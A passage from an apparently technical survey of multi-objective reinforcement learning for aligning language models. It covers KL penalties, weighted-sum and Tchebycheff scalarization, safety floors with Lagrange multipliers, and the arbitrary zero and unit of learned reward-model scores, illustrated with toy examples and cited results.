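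D dominates C, and its weighted reward of 0.9 is far above that of A or B. Yet its probability is negligible at β = 0.5 and only about 0.5% at β = 0.05. The reference policy gives A 200,000 times as often as D, so D needs a reward advantage of β · log 200,000, or about 12.2β, to become as likely as A. Its advantage over A is 0.4, which is enough only if β is below about 0.033. At β = 0.01, D has almost all of the probability.

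These figures describe the best policy for each β, but a training run might never reach it. Algorithms such as GRPO learn only from the responses they sample. With 64 responses per group, as in *DeepSeekMath*, a model that still gives D once in a million responses would need an average of 15,625 groups for this one prompt before D appeared. Training would have settled on A and B long before that. The example exaggerates the problem because it treats the probability of each response as separate. A network uses the same parameters for all its responses, so training on other prompts could make D more likely before it appears.

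The penalty also limits how far changing the weights can move the policy. Leaving D aside, a policy that always gives A achieves (1, 0). But at β = 0.5, putting all the weight on objective 1 yields average scores of only about (0.68, 0.27), because the best policy still gives C nearly half the time. Putting all the weight on objective 2 reverses these scores. At β = 0.05, the same two weightings yield almost exactly (1, 0) and (0, 1). The front reachable by varying the weights therefore depends on the reference policy and β, so two developers with identical reward functions may find different fronts.

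The penalty also limits some objectives more than others. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure. With these rewards, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of success by exp(1/β), which is about 148 at β = 0.2. If the reference policy succeeds 10% of the time, the best policy succeeds 94% of the time, but if the reference policy succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the best policy succeeds only about 1.5% of the time.

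Suppose the first figure is for correct formatting, the second is for a correct proof, and the two are independent. If each earns one point, formatting errors will almost disappear but the proofs will barely improve, despite the equal rewards.

One remedy is to let β vary between prompts. Matrenok and colleagues consider an objective that counts a prompt as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. They prove that it has the same best policy as ordinary training in which each prompt's β is divided by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the success rate of that best policy. With four attempts, the penalty becomes 250 times as strong when p = 0.9 and falls to about a third of its strength when p = 0.1. Training then focuses more on prompts that the model still fails.

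### What MORL uses instead of a fixed reference

Most MORL research includes no penalty for moving away from a reference policy. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) notes that classic formulations generally leave out regularisation terms such as the KL divergence, although these are central to fine-tuning language models. An agent that controls a dam, for example, usually starts with random actions, which nobody wants it to preserve. A bad start can slow its learning or leave it stuck with a poor policy, but it does not change the Pareto front, which is defined only by the rewards and the environment.

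Some MORL algorithms do include a KL term, but they measure the divergence from the previous policy. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) penalize each update for moving away from the policy before it. Because the reference changes with every update, the penalty limits the size of each step but doesn't hold the final policy near the starting one, much like PPO's band on probability ratios. For problems with a finite number of states and actions, they prove that the gap between the policy's utility and the best achievable value shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k updates.

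Their update rule shows how step size relates to total drift. When the rule is applied exactly to a one-step problem with fixed weights, each update multiplies the probabilities by exp(R/α), where α is the strength of the step penalty. After k updates, the policy is proportional to the starting policy times exp(kR/α), which is the best policy for a fixed reference with β = α/k. Ten updates at α = 0.5 therefore give the same policy as a fixed reference with a penalty of 0.05, and fifty updates give the same policy as one with a penalty of 0.01.

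Stopping training early can thus limit divergence from the reference policy, as a penalty does. This fits an observation in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that explicit KL penalties often changed little compared with stopping once the divergence reached a threshold. Training length also matters when interpreting the small values of β that developers report. With β = 0.01, which Meta used for its smaller *Llama 2* models, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies a response's relative odds under the optimal policy by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. No realistic run gets near that optimum, so the final policy depends heavily on when training stops.

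Other MORL algorithms add a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions. This is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, which gives every action the same probability. CAPQL, an earlier algorithm that Kubo and colleagues compare with theirs, works this way. Because its reference stays fixed, a strong bonus can pull the result away from the original objective. In their illustration, CAPQL covers some parts of the Pareto front more densely than others.

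A uniform reference contains no knowledge about which responses are sensible. If it replaced the reference policy in the example, with the four responses equally likely at the start, D would have a probability of 99.9% at β = 0.05 instead of 0.5%. This increase depends on the example having only four possible responses. A uniform policy over text picks every token at random and almost never produces a sentence. The pretrained model makes A, B and C common enough to learn from.

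### A constraint, part of each objective or another objective

In MORL terms, the divergence can act as a constraint, among other roles. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) formulates the problem this way, allowing only policies within a certain divergence of the reference. For one weight vector, this is much the same as a penalty, since a tighter limit corresponds to a larger β.

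A penalty and a limit on divergence from the reference can give different sets of policies when the weights vary. In the A/B/C example at β = 0.5, the best policy's divergence is about 0.001 for equal weights and about 0.21 for objective 1 alone. A developer who varies the weights at a fixed β is therefore comparing policies that have moved very different distances from the reference. A fixed limit would set the same maximum distance for all of them.

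The penalty can also be part of every objective. Because the weights sum to one, subtracting β · KL from the weighted reward gives the same total as subtracting it from each reward before weighting. Kubo and colleagues treat entropy this way in training, adding the same entropy term to every entry of the vector. When every objective includes the penalty, one policy can dominate another with the same rewards just by staying closer to the reference. The equivalence doesn't hold for every utility function. If utility is the product of two scores, for example, subtracting the penalty from each score gives a different result from subtracting it from the product.

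The divergence could instead be a separate objective, with β as its weight. Liu and colleagues come close to this when they describe choosing β as a trade-off between reward and regularisation. If the divergence were an objective, the reference policy would always be on the Pareto front, however poor its rewards, because no other policy has a divergence of zero.

Developers usually keep a model close to the reference because they want fluent text, skills that their rewards don't measure, and some protection against errors in the reward models. The divergence is an easily computed proxy for these goals. When a developer wants to release one model and has decided how much drift is acceptable, it seems most natural to describe the divergence as a constraint. Treating it as another objective is more useful for comparing training methods, because this shows when one method got higher rewards only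 by moving further from the reference.

### Training without the penalty

Many developers of reasoning models now set β to zero, so much of this may look out of date. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) cites several projects from 2025 that did better without the penalty. In the paper's experiments with small models on maths problems, a lower β gave higher accuracy and more stable training. These experiments measured divergence from a sharpened version of the starting model, in which likely responses were even more likely, so they did not quite test the ordinary penalty.

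At β = 0, the reference policy drops out of the objective. The best policy gives only the responses with the highest weighted reward, and the rewards alone define the Pareto front again. In the example, the best policy at equal weights would give only D, regardless of D's starting probability.

Rewards are harder to check outside maths and code, so the case for dropping the penalty is weaker there. Even for reasoning tasks, practitioners differ on whether to use the penalty. Matrenok and colleagues cite work in which a well-designed penalty improved both reasoning and stability.

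Ma and colleagues compared three ways of training a model with 3 billion parameters by PPO, on a mix of chat prompts and on programming problems. With an ordinary KL penalty, the reward levelled off as the policy stopped moving away from the reference. With no penalty, the reward rose at first, then suddenly dropped as the divergence increased sharply. In the third method, the original model received each response and corrected it as lightly as possible. If the corrected response scored higher, the policy also learned to imitate it. The reward kept rising while the policy moved steadily away from its starting point. These results suggest that some restraint was useful, but that it didn't have to hold the policy close to a fixed reference.

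Even when the objective has no penalty for leaving the starting model, that model affects the result because it supplies the responses that training learns from. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) analyses this effect for rewards of 1 or 0. Suppose a checker passes responses A, B and D and fails C. Many policies score perfectly, including one that always gives D. But sampling from the starting model and discarding the failures leaves A and B at about 50% each and D at 2.5 in a million. This policy has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model of any policy with a perfect score. The paper proves that, under simplifying assumptions, policy-gradient training also ends at the closest perfect policy, even though the objective does not reward closeness.

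They also tested the idea on a real model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they trained on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, using GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. For comparison, they trained the same model to imitate example answers. Both methods improved performance on the new task, but the GRPO models kept almost all of their earlier performance on unrelated benchmarks, while the imitation models lost much of theirs.

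A further comparison of four methods helped explain the difference. The two that trained on the model's own samples moved it less from the reference policy than the two that used fixed data, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers. The divergence measured on the new task, KL(π_ref ‖ π), predicted much of the forgetting, with an R² of 0.71 for language models and 0.96 in a small image-classification test. The usual penalty uses the reverse order, KL(π ‖ π_ref).

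Forgetting is a multi-objective problem even when training uses a single reward, because the older skills are objectives that the reward leaves out. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, first trained models for safety, then fine-tuned them on school maths problems without a penalty. The divergence stayed below about 0.3 per token in most settings. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the divergence grew, and helpfulness nearly collapsed at around 0.3 per token, which adds up to 60 over a 200-token answer. Keeping the divergence within the range of ordinary fine-tuning therefore does not guarantee that objectives outside the current reward will survive.

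The theorem about the closest policy also doesn't fully cover training on several rewards, because it assumes that every success earns the same reward, whereas a weighted sum usually takes many values. If D scores higher than A and B, exact training without a penalty will eventually favour D. Learning from the model's own samples doesn't always keep it close to where it started, as the sudden rise in divergence that Ma and colleagues saw shows. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether their findings hold for the largest models.

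Researchers also disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to what the starting model can do. Matrenok and colleagues cite studies in which training raised the success rate on a single attempt, but the advantage over the starting model shrank or reversed when both had many attempts. This suggests that much of the gain came from raising the probability of solutions the starting model could already produce.

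Mittal and colleagues tested this explanation by training some models only to sharpen their own probabilities, without rewarding correct answers. Rewarding correct answers worked better and more consistently, especially on difficult contest problems. The reward clearly added something that sharpening alone did not, but this doesn't prove that the trained models produced solutions their starting models could never have sampled.

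None of these experiments traced a Pareto front over several rewards, so they provide only indirect evidence about multi-objective alignment. Dropping the penalty makes more trade-offs possible in principle, but a developer who wants a response like D still has to get it into the training data, perhaps by sampling far more, starting from a better model, or adding examples of it before reinforcement learning begins.

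## Whether weights or minimum levels can reach every trade-off

After setting the rewards and the penalty, a developer still needs a rule for choosing one policy from the Pareto front, usually maximising a weighted sum. MORL surveys warn that weighted sums can't reach every trade-off, and some papers on language models repeat this as a reason to avoid fixed weights. Others prove that weights can reach the whole front. The two sides mostly disagree about which policies count as available.

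### The warning and the reply

With two rewards, the score vector of each available option is a point on a plane. The weights fix the slope of a straight line, and maximising the weighted sum means moving that line outwards as far as it can go while still touching a point. If the front has a dent, no choice of weights makes the line stop at a point inside it. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this argument against fixed weights in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*.

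In the A/B/C example, response C lies in such a dent. Its weighted score is 0.45 whatever the weights, while the better of A and B always scores at least 0.5, so no weights select C.

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) reply in *Panacea* with a proof that weights are enough for language models. Given any two policies, a third can follow the first with probability p and the second otherwise. Its average scores are p times the first policy's scores plus (1 − p) times the second's. Every point on the straight line between two achievable vectors is therefore also achievable, so the set of achievable vectors is convex, with no dents. By a standard theorem about convex sets, each point on the front has a line that touches the set there without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the weights, which can't be negative because no policy dominates a point on the front.

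In the example, the even mix of A and B scores higher than C on both objectives, so a developer who cares only about averages loses nothing by being unable to select C.

This argument isn't specific to text. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove it for ordinary multi-step MORL. If policies can be random, optimising for every positive weight vector finds all the Pareto-optimal policies and no others, but it can miss some if policies must be deterministic. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, adds that the achievable vectors form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and that each of its corners belongs to a deterministic policy. A policy that randomises afresh in each state can reach every point of the polytope, so the agent doesn't need to remember a coin flip from the start of the episode.

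The fields therefore differ in how acceptable random policies are. A language model normally samples its responses, so its policy is already random. But if a developer always takes the most likely next token, the policy becomes deterministic and the original warning applies again.

The KL penalty complicates the proof slightly. Zhong and colleagues subtract the penalty from each objective and treat the value of a mixed policy as equal to the average of the two policies' values. It can be higher, because the mixture's divergence from the reference policy is at most the average of the two separate divergences. The conclusion still holds, since a mixture that does better than the average can't make the frontier curve inward. For DPO, a random mixture can do worse than the average, but the rescaled geometric mean of the two policies can't, because DPO's objective is concave in the log-ratio of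 the two probabilities. Weights are therefore enough for DPO too, though for a different reason than the paper gives.

### What the proof assumes about the model

Zhong and colleagues assume that the model can represent every probability distribution over responses and that training reaches the maximum for every weight vector. They call both assumptions easy to satisfy. Their theorem also assumes that success is measured by average scores. If a user judges each response by its lower score (an ESR criterion), C is the best choice, and no weights on the raw scores will lead to it.

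A small example shows why the model's flexibility matters. Suppose a reply has two sentences, each either formal or casual. Objective 1 gives one point if both are formal, and objective 2 gives one point if both are casual. A model that can read its first sentence before writing the second can make them match. If it writes formal replies half the time and casual replies the other half, it averages 0.5 points on each objective.

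Suppose a cruder model chooses the tone of each sentence independently, making it formal with probability t. Its average scores are t² and (1 − t)². At t = 0.5 it scores (0.25, 0.25). With equal weights, that is worth 0.25, while always being formal or always being casual is worth 0.5. No other weights select t = 0.5 either. This model's front has a dent, although the set of all possible distributions has none, because the model can't represent most of those distributions.

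*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) reports the same effect in small linear networks that learn several prediction tasks through a shared layer. If the layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, the network can do its best on all tasks at once. The front is then a single point, which any positive weights reach. With a narrower layer, the tasks have to share limited capacity. For three tasks and a layer of width one, the achievable results lie on four intersecting surfaces. In the paper's example, the most balanced Pareto-optimal point is in a valley where the surfaces meet, and no weights reach it.

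A large language model is far more flexible than these networks, but developers often train only a small set of added parameters. Zhong and colleagues report that a very small adapter performed about as well as full fine-tuning on a model with 7 billion parameters. That is encouraging, but a model can perform well on a task without being able to represent every distribution.

Randomising between models can fill a dent that a single model can't. In the two-sentence example, a developer could keep one crude model that is always formal and another that is always casual, and pick one at random for each reply. The average rewards are again (0.5, 0.5), but the developer has to store and serve two models. Hu and colleagues also propose randomisation as a remedy.

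### What the proof assumes about training

An average score is a linear function of the response probabilities, but those probabilities depend non-linearly on the network's parameters. Lu and colleagues conclude that no single fixed weighting can find the best trade-offs in online training. That conclusion is stronger than the mathematics supports. If the network can represent every distribution, the front has no dents, even though the scores depend non-linearly on the parameters. The non-linearity can still stop training from reaching the front.

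They propose two ways to change the reward during training. The first starts from weights the user supplies. After each update, it measures how much the new model adds to the *hypervolume*, the volume of score space that the best models found so far dominate. It then multiplies all rewards in the next update by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the new model added more.

The other method needs no user weights. It starts with equal weights and calculates a separate gradient for each objective, the direction in parameter space that would raise that objective fastest. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and points the same way as the others:

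new wᵢ ∝ old wᵢ · exp(c · gᵢ · (g₁ + … + g_d))

Here gᵢ is the gradient for objective i, the product of the gradients is a dot product, and c is a step size. The aim is to focus training on objectives that can still improve and whose improvement helps the others.

Lu and colleagues mainly tested the methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model, with maths problems. Simple rules scored each answer 0 or 1 on each of accuracy, conciseness and clarity. For comparison, they trained with three fixed weightings, which put 50%, 33% and 25% of the weight on accuracy and split the rest equally between the other two. They used GRPO and two simpler algorithms, REINFORCE and RLOO. The table shows the results for the gradient method, averaged over the Pareto-optimal checkpoints from each run.

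| Algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Best fixed value in each column | 0.836 | 831 | 0.960 |
| GRPO | Gradient method | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | Best fixed value in each column | 0.764 | 1,336 | 0.850 |
| REINFORCE | Gradient method | 0.802 | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| RLOO | Best fixed value in each column | 0.830 | 824 | 0.940 |
| RLOO | Gradient method | 0.820 | 701 | 0.980 |

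The gradient method matched or beat every fixed weighting on all three measures with GRPO and REINFORCE, but lost a little accuracy with RLOO. It reached its front about six updates sooner on average, out of roughly seventy. The model learned to be brief early on, so the weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

The hypervolume method had more mixed results. It improved all three measures in four of the nine comparisons with fixed weights and worsened at least one measure in the other five. Its GRPO results are also hard to interpret. Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so multiplying all the rewards by the same factor does not change the advantages. Either the implementation left out this division or the differences had some other cause, such as chance.

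No available policy can dominate one that maximises a weighted sum of rewards with positive weights, whatever the shape of the front. So when a run with changing weights dominates a run with fixed weights, the most natural explanation is that the fixed run had not reached its optimum. These experiments are therefore evidence about the speed and success of training, and don't show that fixed weights miss parts of the front. To show a dent in the front, researchers would have to find a balanced policy that survives comparison with many weightings, each trained close to its limit, and with random mixtures of the resulting models.

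Even the advantage in training may depend on the settings. Lu and colleagues removed the KL penalty and effectively switched off the limit on each update when they compared the gradient method with its baselines. Their hypervolume experiments used different settings, and in those a fixed weighting with GRPO achieved an accuracy of 0.837, a length of 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.970, almost the same as the gradient method's best result. Their methods brought only limited gains on two other models, for which shorter answers consistently meant lower accuracy. Changing the weights seems most useful when objectives improve at different speeds, and less useful when they conflict.

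Changing the weights during training could in principle help with a real dent. With equal weights, the crude model that chooses two tones independently has an unstable equilibrium at t = 0.5, so any small change moves it towards always formal or always casual. A rule that shifted weight to whichever objective was behind could keep it in the middle. The gradient method doesn't do this, because it favours objectives with large gradients rather than low scores.

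### How policies move as the weights change

Even with a convex front and perfect training, a developer may not get the trade-off that the weights seem to specify. Without a KL penalty, the best policy in the A/B/C example is "always A" for any weight above 0.5 on objective 1 and "always B" for any weight below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every mixture of A and B is equally good. A policy that gives A 70% of the time is therefore optimal for some weights, as the theorem states, but every other mixture is optimal for the same weights, so training could return any of them. Qiu and colleagues illustrate the same problem with two actions worth (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2).

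The penalty removes these ties, so each weight vector has exactly one best policy. That policy changes smoothly with the weights, although the change can still be abrupt in practice. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often and the weight on objective 1 rises from 0.49 to 0.51. At β = 0.5, A's share of the A and B responses rises from 49% to 51%. At β = 0.01, it rises from 12% to 88%.

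Evenly spaced weights therefore give unevenly spaced results. The next table sets β to 0.1 and uses the earlier reference policy, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

| Weight on objective 1 | Average score on objective 1 | Average score on objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

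Raising the weight from 0.25 to 0.5 moves the result more than six times as far as raising it from 0 to 0.25. Five training runs at evenly spaced weights would produce two nearly identical models at each end of the front and leave most of it unexplored.

*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) derives a formula for this speed. In a one-step problem with a KL penalty, the speed is proportional to 1/β, to a factor that depends only on the weight, and to the variance under the current policy of r₁ − r₂, the difference between a response's two rewards. The result therefore moves quickly when the policy is divided between responses that favour different objectives, and slowly when nearly all its responses are of one kind.

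For real models, nobody knows this variance in advance at every weight. SURF starts with evenly spaced weights, trains a policy at each one for a while, and measures the distances between neighbouring results. It then chooses new weights that should make the distances equal and continues training the existing policies. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under suitable smoothness conditions and with enough training per round, the estimated spacing converges to the true spacing, up to an error that shrinks with the square of the number of policies.

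One test of SURF used summaries of Reddit posts, a model with half a billion parameters, and reward models for quality and factual accuracy. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring results was 5.9 times the smallest. With SURF it was 2.9 times, though the standard deviation of 5.4 makes this figure very uncertain. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30. A test on one small model is weak evidence about larger ones, but the uneven spacing produced by evenly spaced weights follows from the mathematics and should be common.

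### Tchebycheff scalarization

*Tchebycheff scalarization* judges a policy by its worst shortfall. The developer chooses an ideal score zᵢ for each objective, at least as high as any policy can achieve, and minimises

the largest of wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ) over all objectives i

With ideal scores of 1 and equal weights, A and B each have a largest weighted shortfall of 0.5, while C's is 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275. If the model has to give the same response every time, this rule selects C. If it can choose at random, the rule selects the even mixture of A and B, whose largest weighted shortfall is only 0.25.

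The rule also breaks the ties that make weighted sums hard to control. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the best random policy makes the two weighted shortfalls equal. If it gives A with probability p, then 0.7(1 − p) = 0.3p, so p = 0.7. Each weighting now gives a different point on the line between A and B. Qiu and colleagues prove that the method can find every Pareto-optimal policy, whether or not policies can be random. They recommend it for MORL mainly because the weights control which trade-off it finds.

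One drawback is that it may also return policies that are only *weakly* Pareto optimal. No other policy beats them on every objective, but one may match them on some objectives and beat them on the rest. Grand-Clément shows this for a closely related rule, which maximises the lowest score. Under this rule, a policy worth (1, 1) ties with one worth (1, 2) because both have a lowest score of 1. But if the solution is unique, it is Pareto optimal.

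Here too, it matters whether averaging comes before or after taking the largest shortfall. Zhong and colleagues prove their theorem for shortfalls in average scores, but their formula for training on rewards takes the largest shortfall of each response and then averages. With equal weights and no KL penalty, that formula would give the mixture of A and B an average shortfall of 0.5, and C would win with 0.275. The formula suits a user who cares about each response, but it solves a different problem from the one in the theorem.

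They also found the method less suitable for training on rewards than for DPO, because the highest possible reward is hard to determine, while DPO's objective has a known upper limit of zero. For a language model trained on rewards, Tchebycheff scalarization is probably worth using when outputs must be deterministic, when the model's front has a dent, or when a developer needs a particular mixture and is training without a KL penalty. Otherwise, a weighted sum is simpler and usually enough.

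### Setting a minimum level

A developer may find it easier to ask for "as helpful as possible, but with at least this much safety" than to give a weight. Such a rule maximises one objective while keeping each of the others at or above a minimum level. In the A/B/C example, suppose the developer maximises objective 1 and requires an average of at least 0.4 on objective 2. The table compares this rule with the others, without a KL penalty.

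| Rule | Same response every time | Random choice between responses |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | A or B | Any mixture of A and B |
| Weighted sum, 0.7 and 0.3 | A | A |
| Tchebycheff, equal weights | C | A 50%, B 50% |
| Tchebycheff, 0.7 and 0.3 | A | A 70%, B 30% |
| Maximise objective 1, at least 0.4 on objective 2 | C | A 60%, B 40% |

A floor can select C even though no weights can, because A falls below the floor and B scores lower than C on objective 1. A developer can reach every point on a front, including points in its dents, by moving the floor, if training solves the constrained problem exactly.

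In practice, developers usually turn the floor back into a weight. They subtract the floor b from the second reward, multiply the result by a number λ ≥ 0, the *Lagrange multiplier*, and maximise

the expected value of r₁ + λ(r₂ − b) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Training alternates between improving the policy and changing λ. The multiplier λ rises when the average of r₂ is below the floor and falls when it is above, but never goes below zero. It is therefore a weight that is learned during training, and the developer sets the floor instead of the weight.

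With the usual reference policy, β = 0.5 and a floor of 0.4 on objective 2, the best policy at λ = 0 scores only 0.27 on that objective. Raising λ to about 0.67 lifts the score to the floor, with an average of about 0.54 on objective 1. The rewards then have weights of 1 and 0.67. Dividing the whole objective by 1.67 makes the weights sum to one, but it also shrinks β, so the same policy is the best one for weights of 0.6 and 0.4 with β = 0.3. Learning a multiplier therefore changes both the balance between the objectives and how far the policy moves from the reference.

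Grand-Clément uses multipliers to prove that every Pareto-optimal vector on a polytope maximises some weighted sum of the objectives. The proof starts with any such vector and maximises the unweighted sum of the objectives, requiring each to stay at least as high as it is at that vector. No objective can rise without another falling, so the vector solves this problem. Because the set is a polytope, the requirements have multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0, and the vector also maximises the weighted sum in which objective i has weight 1 + λᵢ.

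This relationship also gives multipliers the same limits as weights. If the model must always give the same response, no λ makes C the maximum of r₁ + λr₂, even though C solves the constrained problem. A scores highest when λ is below 1, and B does when λ is above 1. At exactly 1, A and B tie, and C scores below both.

### Making the last model meet the floor

This switching between A and B is also a problem when random policies are available but there is no KL penalty. The right policy for a floor of 0.4 gives A 60% of the time. When λ is just below 1, the best policy always gives A, which falls short of the floor, so λ rises. Once λ passes 1, the best policy always gives B, which exceeds the floor, so λ falls again. The average of these policies over time may be close to the right mixture, but the developer releases the final model, which may be far from it.

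*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) studies this problem and compares the existing methods. Safe RLHF, an early example from 2024, limits the average harm score of responses and trains the policy for a few steps between changes to the multiplier. This takes little compute but doesn't guarantee that the last policy is good. Other methods train the policy almost to completion before each change, which takes a lot of compute. A third approach calculates the multipliers first, assuming that the policy will exactly match the exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, and then trains only once. A real network may not match the formula, so the trained policy may fall below the minimum level.

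Their own method predicts the next update and corrects for it. In the language-model version, the multiplier moves according to 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁, where gₜ is the current gradient and gₜ₋₁ the previous one. If the policy is already moving back towards the floor, the multiplier slows down before overshooting.

They prove that the last policy and multiplier converge to the optimum, and that a bound on the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The proof assumes that the algorithm can choose any distribution over responses, that rewards are bounded, that some policy exceeds every floor, and that the reference policy gives every response at least some minimum probability. For a trained network, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum. The size of this neighbourhood depends on the error in each update and on the minimum probability of a response, which is extremely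 small for long texts.

In a toy test, the model chooses between two responses. The first has a reward of 1 and a safety score of −0.7, and the second has a reward of 0 and a safety score of 0.3. The average safety score must be at least zero, so the model may give the first response at most 30% of the time. The reference policy already gives it exactly 30% of the time, which makes it the best policy. With the chosen step sizes and a small KL penalty (β = 0.05), the standard method kept oscillating around this solution while the new method converged to it, so a small KL penalty doesn't guarantee stable training.

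They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 27,000 prompts, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The new method met the safety limit and scored higher on both helpfulness and safety than the standard one, which became less safe by the end. However, Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen large step sizes that would make the standard method unstable. The results show that the new method tolerates poor settings better, but not how much it would improve on a well-tuned standard method.

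The MOPO algorithm in Agnihotri's *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) also maximises a primary objective while keeping secondary ones above adjustable thresholds, but it updates the policy with closed-form formulas. Agnihotri reports that MOPO works for models with billions of parameters and isn't very sensitive to its settings. The thesis also gives a condition on the thresholds that guarantees a Pareto-optimal solution. Developers can't choose thresholds freely, because no policy can meet one that is too high and one that is low enough has no effect.

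### Constraints and strict priorities in MORL

Reinforcement learning had a theory of minimum levels and limits long before chat models. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, an agent maximises its reward while keeping the total or long-run average of one or more costs below set limits. For example, a delivery robot might have to limit its average energy use over a month. Agnihotri notes that multiplier methods often oscillate or fail to enforce the constraints in this setting too, so the instability isn't unique to language models.

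The main difference is what the constraint averages over. A robot's constraint can average over time, so the robot can use more energy today and save some tomorrow. When a language model answers separate prompts, each episode ends with the response, so the usual constraint averages over prompts and responses instead. This allows the "safety compensation" that Peng and colleagues observed. Setting a minimum for every response avoids this but is much stricter. If each response must score at least 0.4, the policy that mixes A and B is no longer allowed, because A always scores below 0.4, and C becomes the best choice. With a learned reward, the developer also has to decide what a score of 0.4 means, because such scores have no fixed zero.

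*Lexicographic* methods in MORL rank the objectives in a strict order of priority. The agent first maximises the most important objective, and uses the next one only to choose between policies that tie on the first. If objective 2 comes first in the A/B/C example, the agent always chooses B, even if C is only slightly less safe and much more helpful.

Strict priorities carry over poorly to language models. Reward models give continuous scores, so exact ties between responses are rare and the second objective hardly ever has an effect. If the first objective includes a KL penalty, exactly one policy maximises it, so there are no ties. To give lower priorities any influence, a developer has to accept slightly less than the maximum on the first objective, which amounts to setting a minimum level for it.

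Some MORL methods explicitly rank objectives by priority, treating every score above a threshold as equally good before moving on to the next objective. Meta's switching rule for *Llama 2* comes close, with a threshold of 0.15 on the safety score. Unlike a true priority rule, it puts both scores on the same scale, so a response could lose reward by becoming slightly safer. A developer could avoid this by adding a constant to the reward of every response that passes the threshold, large enough that no passing response scores below a failing one.

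## Learned reward models as objectives

A minimum score of 0.4 means little unless the score's unit and zero point are known. In MORL, they usually are. For example, a dam operator can measure irrigation in cubic metres of water. If the records switch to litres, the operator can divide the weight on irrigation by 1,000 to keep the same trade-off. The designer may have chosen a poor measure, but the environment returns it as part of the task and, in the theory, more of it is better by assumption.

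No instrument measures helpfulness, so developers usually fit a network to annotators' comparisons between responses and use its output as the objective. These comparisons don't fix the zero of the reward scale, and its unit depends on how consistently the annotators agreed. They also cover only the kinds of responses that annotators saw, so the score can be wrong when training produces other kinds.

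### The zero and the unit of a learned score

The usual formula for fitting scores to comparisons is the *Bradley–Terry model*, from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

A constant added to every score cancels out, even if its value c(x) differs from prompt to prompt:

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Since annotators compare responses to the same prompt, no amount of their data can tell the two reward functions apart.

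The unit comes from the level of agreement. If a share p of annotators prefers the better response, the gap that fits best is log(p / (1 − p)):

| Share preferring the better response | Gap between the scores |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula from a more general model in which the probability is σ(μ/s). If μ is the average difference in quality and s is the spread of judgements around it, comparisons determine only the ratio of the two. A large difference judged erratically can therefore look the same as a small one judged reliably.

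Careless labelling therefore shrinks the gaps between scores. Suppose 90% of annotators would prefer one response, but a quarter of the labels are flipped by mistake. The share of labels favouring that response is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and the gap between the two responses' scores falls from 2.20 to 0.85. If this happens in the safety data but not in the helpfulness data, equal weights will unintentionally give safety much less influence.

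Agreement is also a poor measure of importance. If 99% of raters notice that a response has broken formatting, the gap is 4.60. If only 60% notice that medical advice is subtly dangerous, the gap is 0.41.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how several published reward models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The scores differed greatly in scale and range, so a developer who adds the outputs of two downloaded reward models is choosing a trade-off between them largely by accident.

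### Where the constant matters

The constant c(x) has no effect on the best policy for a given prompt. Under a KL penalty, it multiplies the weight of every response by the same factor, exp(c(x)/β), and dividing by the normalizer Z(x) cancels this factor. GRPO also cancels the constant by subtracting the group's mean reward. The same is true of a weighted sum of learned rewards, because the weighted constants add up to another constant.

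Adding the same constant to a reward model's scores for every response to a prompt doesn't affect a comparison of two policies on the same prompts, because both averages shift by the same amount. But the constant can differ between prompts, so a model that averages 1.2 on coding prompts and 0.3 on medical ones may or may not be more helpful with code.

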